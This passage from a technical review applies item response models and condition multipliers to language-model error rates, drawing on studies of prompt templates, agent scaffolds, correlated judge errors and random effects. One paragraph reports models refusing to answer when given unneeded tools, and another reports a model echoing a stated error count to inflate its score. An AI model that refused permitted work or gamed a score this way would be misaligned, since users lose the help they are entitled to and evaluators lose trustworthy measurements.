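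A serious objection to multipliers for prompt format is that they may partly measure the scoring program, if rigid scoring misreads some formats. Such misreading could also create false interactions between model and format, since a program might fail only on one model's way of using one format. Jadhav and colleagues found that o3-mini solved 59.8% of problems with a bare prompt but 88.6% on average with JSON. They attribute this to the model's hidden reasoning, but their program may have often failed to extract the code from o3-mini's free-form replies.

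But better scoring does not remove all sensitivity. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. The answer was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall and 48% of those from the hardest science benchmark. Average accuracy stayed steady because gains and losses cancelled out. Rigid matching also cannot easily explain the effect of unnecessary tools, because Paturi and colleagues used a model as the judge and many of the failures were refusals to answer.

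Some scoring methods can also make following the prompt look like skill. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026) tested how well six models found language errors in 123 passages under five prompts, one of which stated the true number of errors. When the prompt gave this number, GPT-5.4's count score, which is based on how many errors a model reports and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.58 to 0.99. Its score for finding the right errors stayed at 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored the stated number, and its count score hardly changed. The prompt's effect on the count score therefore depends strongly on the model, but much of this interaction reflects whether the model repeats the number it was given.

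The measured effect also depends on the definition of an error. Parkinson and colleagues tested their notes about authority and an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would do the job, separately and together, on 544 tasks and eight models. The notes alone considerably reduced errors defined as using a powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones. They were much less effective against errors defined as any use of a powerful tool, because most models still used one after the ordinary tools had failed once. Adding the instruction to the notes more often prevented any use of powerful tools.

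### Random in tests, tangled in use

Researchers can put the same question to the same model under every combination of conditions, without the model remembering earlier attempts, which would be impossible with control-room crews. This is also cheap; Parkinson and colleagues paid about $118 for 13,600 runs on commercial services. Testing every combination removes the co-variation between conditions that distorts estimates from event reports, provided that changing one condition does not also change another. Adding tools, for example, lengthens the context.

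In use, prompt, context and tool conditions occur together. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, read simulated airline and retail conversations in which GPT-4o acted as the customer-service agent. As conversations grew longer, the agent forgot parts of the customer's request, lost track of company rules and had more trouble choosing between tools with similar names. One prompting method often led it to call a tool too early, receive an error message and only then ask the customer for details, which made the conversation longer still. An error can worsen the conditions for the next step, just as a failed action can raise a crew's stress.

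A developer who estimated multipliers from logs of such conversations would face the same confounding as an analyst working from plant incident records. A crossed test avoids this problem, but converting its multipliers into an average error rate in use still requires knowing how often long contexts, large catalogues and failed calls occur together.

The published tests do not yet provide a full set of multipliers for even one model. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a design that tests all eight on/off combinations of three tools, and other experiments cross two kinds of condition. No experiment found so far crosses prompt wording, context length and tool availability, so how the effects of all three combine is unknown.

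## Item response models of language model errors

A developer who wanted an error rate for every combination of twenty prompt wordings, five context lengths and ten sets of tools would have to run each task 1,000 times. The alternative is to test some of the combinations and predict the rest with a latent difficulty model, which explains successes and errors by unobserved task difficulty and model ability. Most latent difficulty models come from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams.

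The theory gives each task a difficulty and each test-taker, here a language model, an ability. Researchers estimate both from a table of who succeeded at what. With $b_j$ for the difficulty of task $j$, $\theta_i$ for the ability of language model $i$ and $p_{ij}$ for the probability of an error,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j - \theta_i$$

Most papers write the same formula for success, with the signs reversed. A language model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task fails half the time. If its ability is 2 units higher, the odds of an error are $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, which is an error rate of 12%. This is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, $a_j$, for each task:

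$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j(b_j - \theta_i)$$

One extra unit of ability divides the odds of an error by 2.7 on a task with a discrimination of 1 and by 7.4 on a task with a discrimination of 2.

Condition factors enter as further terms. In the one-parameter model with two conditions,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j - \theta_i + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \delta x_1 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the first condition is present and 0 if not, and likewise for $x_2$. The first condition alone multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{\gamma_1}$. The last term is the interaction on the odds scale. A researcher can also let $\gamma_1$ differ between language models or between tasks, which adds interactions of the condition with each of them.

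### One odds multiplier on easy and hard tasks

Suppose a condition multiplies the odds of an error by 5 on every task.

| Error rate without the condition | Error rate with it | Multiplier for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 35.7% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 1.1 |

No constant multiplier for the error rate fits this table. Applying the multiplier of 1.7 from the 50% tasks to the easiest tasks gives a predicted error rate of 1.7%, about a third of the true figure. Applying the multiplier of 4.8 from the easiest tasks to the 50% tasks gives an impossible error rate of 240%.

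Multiple-choice questions need a further correction, because a language model can get some answers right by chance. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the usual three-parameter formula, which adds a lowest possible success rate. With four options that rate is about 25%, so the error rate cannot go above about 75%. An error rate of 50% is two thirds of that maximum, or odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds by 5 gives 10 to 1, which is an error rate of 10/11 of 75%, or 68%. Without the correction it would be 83%.

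Without interaction terms, the basic formula combines conditions exactly as SPAR-H's correction does. Any gain has to come from estimating all the effects at once, with a separate difficulty for each task.

### Estimating effects together

In the control-room example with 10,000 attempts, comparing one condition at a time gave multipliers of 4.5 for short time and 3.7 for stress, but the true values were 3 and 2. Fitting both terms together to the same record gave odds multipliers of about 3.1 and 2.0, and predicted the correct 6% error rate for a crew that is both hurried and stressed.

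Joint fitting also reduces the error from duplicate labels. Suppose a developer logs "many tools" and "long prompt" as separate conditions, but every log has both or neither, and together they multiply the odds of an error by 9. Splitting this into 9 and 1 fits the data as well as splitting it into 3 and 3. Either split gives the right prediction when both conditions are present, so the effect is counted only once. But the prediction for a long prompt without many tools is a guess, because it depends on the split.

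Estimating task difficulty removes another kind of confounding. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and half are hard, with an error rate of 50%. A tool makes no difference to either rate, but language models use it on 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones. The error rate is then 40.2% with the tool and 10.8% without, so the tool appears to multiply errors by 3.7. Fitting a separate difficulty for each task removes this apparent effect because it compares attempts at the same task, provided that each task was attempted both with and without the tool.

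Task difficulty matters even in a balanced experiment. The next table uses the same easy and hard tasks, with two conditions that each multiply the odds of an error by 5 and do not interact.

| Conditions | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 50.0% | 25.5% |
| Either one alone | 4.8% | 83.3% | 44.1% |
| Both | 20.2% | 96.2% | 58.2% |

A researcher who saw only the averages would predict 62.6% for both conditions together by adding, 64.5% by multiplying the odds and 76.2% by multiplying the error rates. All three predictions are too high, so the researcher would report that the conditions weaken each other, although they do not interact on the odds scale for any task. Averaging across tasks could also explain some of the interaction in the crossed experiment on calculators and distractors, where joint error rates were lower than those predicted by multiplying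 the odds. The results for individual questions would show how much.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes a one-parameter model of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools. It warns that the estimate of a task's difficulty may absorb factors such as strict grading, and that the estimate of an agent's ability may absorb the quality of its tools. Any condition that never varied in the data ends up in one of these two estimates. If every task in a benchmark came with 30,000 tokens of context, the difficulty estimates already include the effect of length. A developer who then adds a length term from another experiment counts length twice, much as a SPAR-H analyst counts ordinary bad conditions twice by adjusting for them if the nominal HEP already reflects them.

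### PromptEval and a hundred prompt templates

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early application of item response models to prompt wording. Its method, PromptEval, estimates how a language model's score varies over a large set of templates without running them all. PromptEval fits a separate item response model to each language model, so the templates take the place of the test-takers. Each template has an "ability" and each question has a difficulty. In some versions, a template's ability depends on features such as line breaks and colons, which act as condition factors without interactions.

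The data came from three benchmarks: MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and LMentry. For MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 language models with 100 templates each. The other two benchmarks had between 136 and 259 templates per task. PromptEval was given between 200 and 1,600 results for each language model and task, and 200 is about 1% of the total on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Every version of PromptEval estimated the spread of scores better than the baseline, which simply averaged the available results for each template. With 200 results, PromptEval could estimate the median template's score accurately, but it needed more to estimate the scores of the best and worst templates.

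This is a lenient test of the formula, even though most of the combinations it predicts are unseen. Errors on individual questions can cancel within a template's score. The measure also compares the estimated and true scores after sorting each list, so PromptEval could swap the scores of a good template and a bad one without increasing the measured error. A separate experiment on finding the best template does penalise such swaps, and PromptEval did better than an existing method in that experiment.

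The same data are evidence against a template having the same effect across subjects and language models. Maia Polo and colleagues measured how consistently templates ranked, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Across subjects, the most consistent language model reached only 0.45. Across language models, they found no coherent preference for particular templates. PromptEval avoids this problem by fitting each language model and subject separately, which means a developer cannot apply a template's effect to a new language model.

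### Predicting untested pairs of language model and scaffold

A stricter test is to predict a language model's results under a condition in which nobody has tried it. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, did this for coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that supplies its tools, its system prompt and often a way to search for information. A scaffold is thus a bundle of prompt and tool conditions. With $\theta_m$ for the ability of the language model and $\theta_s$ for that of the scaffold, Ge and colleagues use

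$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_j - \theta_m - \theta_s$$

In a fit to four benchmarks, the scaffold ForgeCode has an ability of 0.769 and the scaffold Terminus 2 has an ability of −0.490. Replacing Terminus 2 with ForgeCode should therefore multiply the odds of success by about 3.5 for any language model and any task. A success rate of 10% would rise to 28%, and a rate of 90% would rise to 97%.

They tested the predictions on held-out agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

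| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Language model plus scaffold | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard model fitted to all results, including those held out | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive formula closes 80% to 88% of the gap between the simple baseline and the best that a one-ability model could do. This is useful to a developer who wants to know which tasks an untested pair is likely to solve.

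It is much weaker evidence that effects combine additively on this scale. The baseline leaves out both the language model and the scaffold, so much of the improvement may come from knowing which language model is stronger. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged.

Ge and colleagues compared adding the language model's and scaffold's abilities with seven other combining rules on held-out results from SWE-bench Verified. Addition gave an AUC of 0.939. Six of the other rules scored between 0.933 and 0.939, while the harmonic mean scored only 0.815. Using only the larger ability and using only the smaller each gave 0.937, although these rules imply very different ways for a language model and a scaffold to work together. A version with an interaction, which let some language models respond more strongly to scaffolds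 than others, also scored 0.939.

Co-variation also affects the estimates of scaffold ability. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once, and those paired with a strong language model tend to receive high estimates. The fit cannot use a single agent to separate a good scaffold from a good match between scaffold and language model. Ge and colleagues also caution that additivity may stop holding as developers train language models together with specialised scaffolds.

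### Conditions that matter more on some tasks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the interactions that the additive formula leaves out. The study analyses 29,923 attempts by 54 language models with 13 scaffolds on nine agent benchmarks. Its formula has terms for tasks, language models and scaffolds, and for each pair of these. The terms are *random effects*, which means they are assumed to be draws from a common distribution whose spread is estimated from the data, rather than each being estimated freely. A scaffold with few results then gets an estimate close to the average, so one lucky run doesn't produce an extreme value.

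The effect of a scaffold differed from task to task. There was an 84% probability that the interaction between tasks and scaffolds varied more than the interaction between tasks and language models. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without much changing its overall score, and a single ability value for each scaffold cannot represent this.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly the same language models rank on the same tasks under two different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. The estimates are imprecise because most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds. The interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

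These findings are compatible with the additive formula's high AUC. Most pairs of a success and a failure differ greatly in task difficulty or language model strength, and any reasonable formula ranks those pairs correctly. Interactions determine the order in close cases, such as which of two good language models will do better with a given scaffold.

More tasks would not help much with those cases, because the formula for the reliability of a ranking divides the interaction between language models and scaffolds by the number of scaffolds, not the number of tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Few combinations of language model, scaffold and task had repeated attempts, so a particular combination that works badly together looks the same as bad luck.

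Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates against rankings on four other benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for the plain average of the original scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involve only six or seven language models, and the intervals overlap.

A condition can also change how sharply performance depends on the task. For language models that grade other models' answers, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each version of the grading prompt (the original, one with a typo, one with a changed line break, a paraphrase) its own discrimination and thresholds. A version with low discrimination narrows the gap between the grades of good and bad answers, so its effect on the grade varies in size, and possibly direction, from answer to answer. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) suggests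 that simple terms may capture little of language models' errors. It attributes only 15% of the variance in these errors to the items and related interactions, and describes the errors as spread over complicated interactions with the model and the prompt.

### More than one ability

The one- and two-parameter models both assume that if one language model is better than another on any task, it is better on all of them. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found exceptions among 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. One of the benchmark's tasks, Web of Lies, has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No".

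| Language model | "Yes" questions | "No" questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 100% | 0% | 48.8% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0% | 100% | 51.2% |
| calme | 91% | 92% | 91.6% |

Each of the first two language models is certain to get one kind of question right and the other wrong, as it would if it always gave the same answer. An item response model with a single ability for each language model would instead predict that both have about an even chance on a typical question.

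Multidimensional models replace the single ability with several and let each task draw on them to different degrees. Luo and colleagues use a relative of these. Their fit places every language model and every question at a point on a map, and the probability of an error rises with the distance between the two:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j - \theta_i + \lVert z_i - w_j \rVert$$

$z_i$ is the position of the language model, and $w_j$ is the position of the question. On the map, "Yes" and "No" questions from the same task often form separate clusters.

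Luo and colleagues tested whether the map improves prediction by withholding about a tenth of the results from 100 language models, ten times over. The comparison model already had a term for each language model on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map lowered the average log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, from 0.354 to 0.332. This means the typical probability given to what happened rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. The gain was small but appeared in all ten tests. All the language models and questions were in the training data, so the test does not show how well the map would predict new ones.

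Adjusting for a condition's estimated effect is also a poor substitute for changing the condition. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues ranked 17 language models using the probability they gave to option labels, such as "A" or "B", and then using the text of the options without labels. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. When the researchers added terms for label preferences and removed their estimated contribution, the correlation fell to 0.88, so the adjustment moved the ranking further from the one obtained without labels.

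Claims that several abilities predict a language model's answers better than one depend on a fair comparison. *Beyond Scores* (2026) tested a multidimensional model and a one-ability model on unseen questions, and both gave every unseen question the same default difficulty. For a given language model, the one-ability model therefore predicted the same chance of a correct answer on all these questions and could not distinguish between them. It scored an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing, while the multidimensional model did better.

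### Errors that share a cause

Item response models also assume that errors are independent once ability, difficulty and the recorded conditions are known, so a language model's failure on one task should not then help predict whether it will fail the next. Developers rely on this assumption whenever they multiply the error rates of two checks to find the chance that both fail.

Errors can be strongly correlated without violating the assumption. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which eight classifiers built on language models answered each of 20 prompts 100 times. Across all prompts, correlations between pairs of classifiers reached 0.69, because some prompts were hard for all the classifiers. Within a single prompt, the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.15, and a statistical test rejected joint independence for only one of the 20 prompts, the number expected by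 chance.

This supports independence given the exact prompt, which is a weaker condition than an item response model needs. Separate runs on a fixed prompt differ only by random sampling, so there is little to make their errors correlated. An item response model replaces the prompt with one number for its difficulty. If two language models misread the same kind of question and other models do not, the two models' errors stay correlated among questions of equal difficulty.

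The distinction matters for panels of language models that vote on an answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\phi$,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

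All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty alone could produce a number of that size. If each judge errs 90% of the time on 100 hard items and 10% of the time on 900 easy ones, with errors independent within each group, all nine will be wrong on about 39 items.

When all nine judges were wrong, 51% of the confusions came from answering "contradiction" too readily, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of the items. This looks like a shared bias, which a difficulty score would not explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason to expect such biases. When two models both err, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they have the same developer or base architecture. More accurate models also agree more on their mistakes, so choosing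 the best ones for a panel does not make their errors independent.

Researchers can check the assumption by subtracting the predicted results from the actual ones and correlating what is left. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) did this for pairs of questions and found average correlations of 0.004 on the benchmark HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An average near zero is weak evidence, because positive and negative correlations can cancel out. In Web of Lies, for example, about half the pairs of questions have the same answer and half have different answers. If the correlation were 0.5 for the first kind and −0.5 for the second, the average would be −0.002. The share of large correlations is better evidence, and on HellaSwag only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.20. That test would still miss a cause that affected one run of the evaluation and not another.

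### Random effects for unrecorded conditions

Suppose a search service that an agent relies on is down in 5% of sessions. The agent fails 6% of its tasks when the service works and 86% when it does not, which averages 10%. A developer who treats errors as independent puts the chance of failing two tasks in the same session at 1%. The correct figure is

$$0.95 \times 0.06^2 + 0.05 \times 0.86^2 \approx 0.040$$

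or four times as high. The errors correlate at 0.34, so by the formula for the judges, 1,000 tasks run in sessions of ten are about as informative as 250 independent ones. The developer's error margins would be half as wide as they should be.

If the logs record the outages, adding a condition term for them makes errors within a session independent again. If they do not, a researcher can add a random effect for each session, which raises or lowers the odds of an error on all its tasks together. The fit then predicts more joint failures and gives wider margins of error, but it does not identify the search service as the cause. If someone later records the outages, the researcher has to estimate the session effect again, because the old estimate includes the outages and using it alongside the new condition term would count them twice.

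Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, offer a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It can group results by language model, subject, question and repeated attempt, and they recommend it even for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where separate estimates would be unstable. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, account for similarities between test prompts by grouping the prompts by meaning and letting each group share an effect. On tests of resistance to hostile prompts, this method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

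Random effects can also separate questions that a language model always gets wrong from those it gets wrong occasionally. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fits a random-effects model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, compares two tasks on which a set of language models averaged about 83%. Their results varied more between questions about tables of data than between questions about logical fallacies, but were more consistent on each question.

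The difference matters to a developer who plans to let a language model retry questions. If the model always fails the same 17% of questions, a second attempt leaves the error rate at 17%. If it instead has an independent 17% chance of failing each question on each attempt, both attempts fail only 2.9% of the time. Neither an average error rate nor a benchmark with one attempt per question can distinguish these cases.
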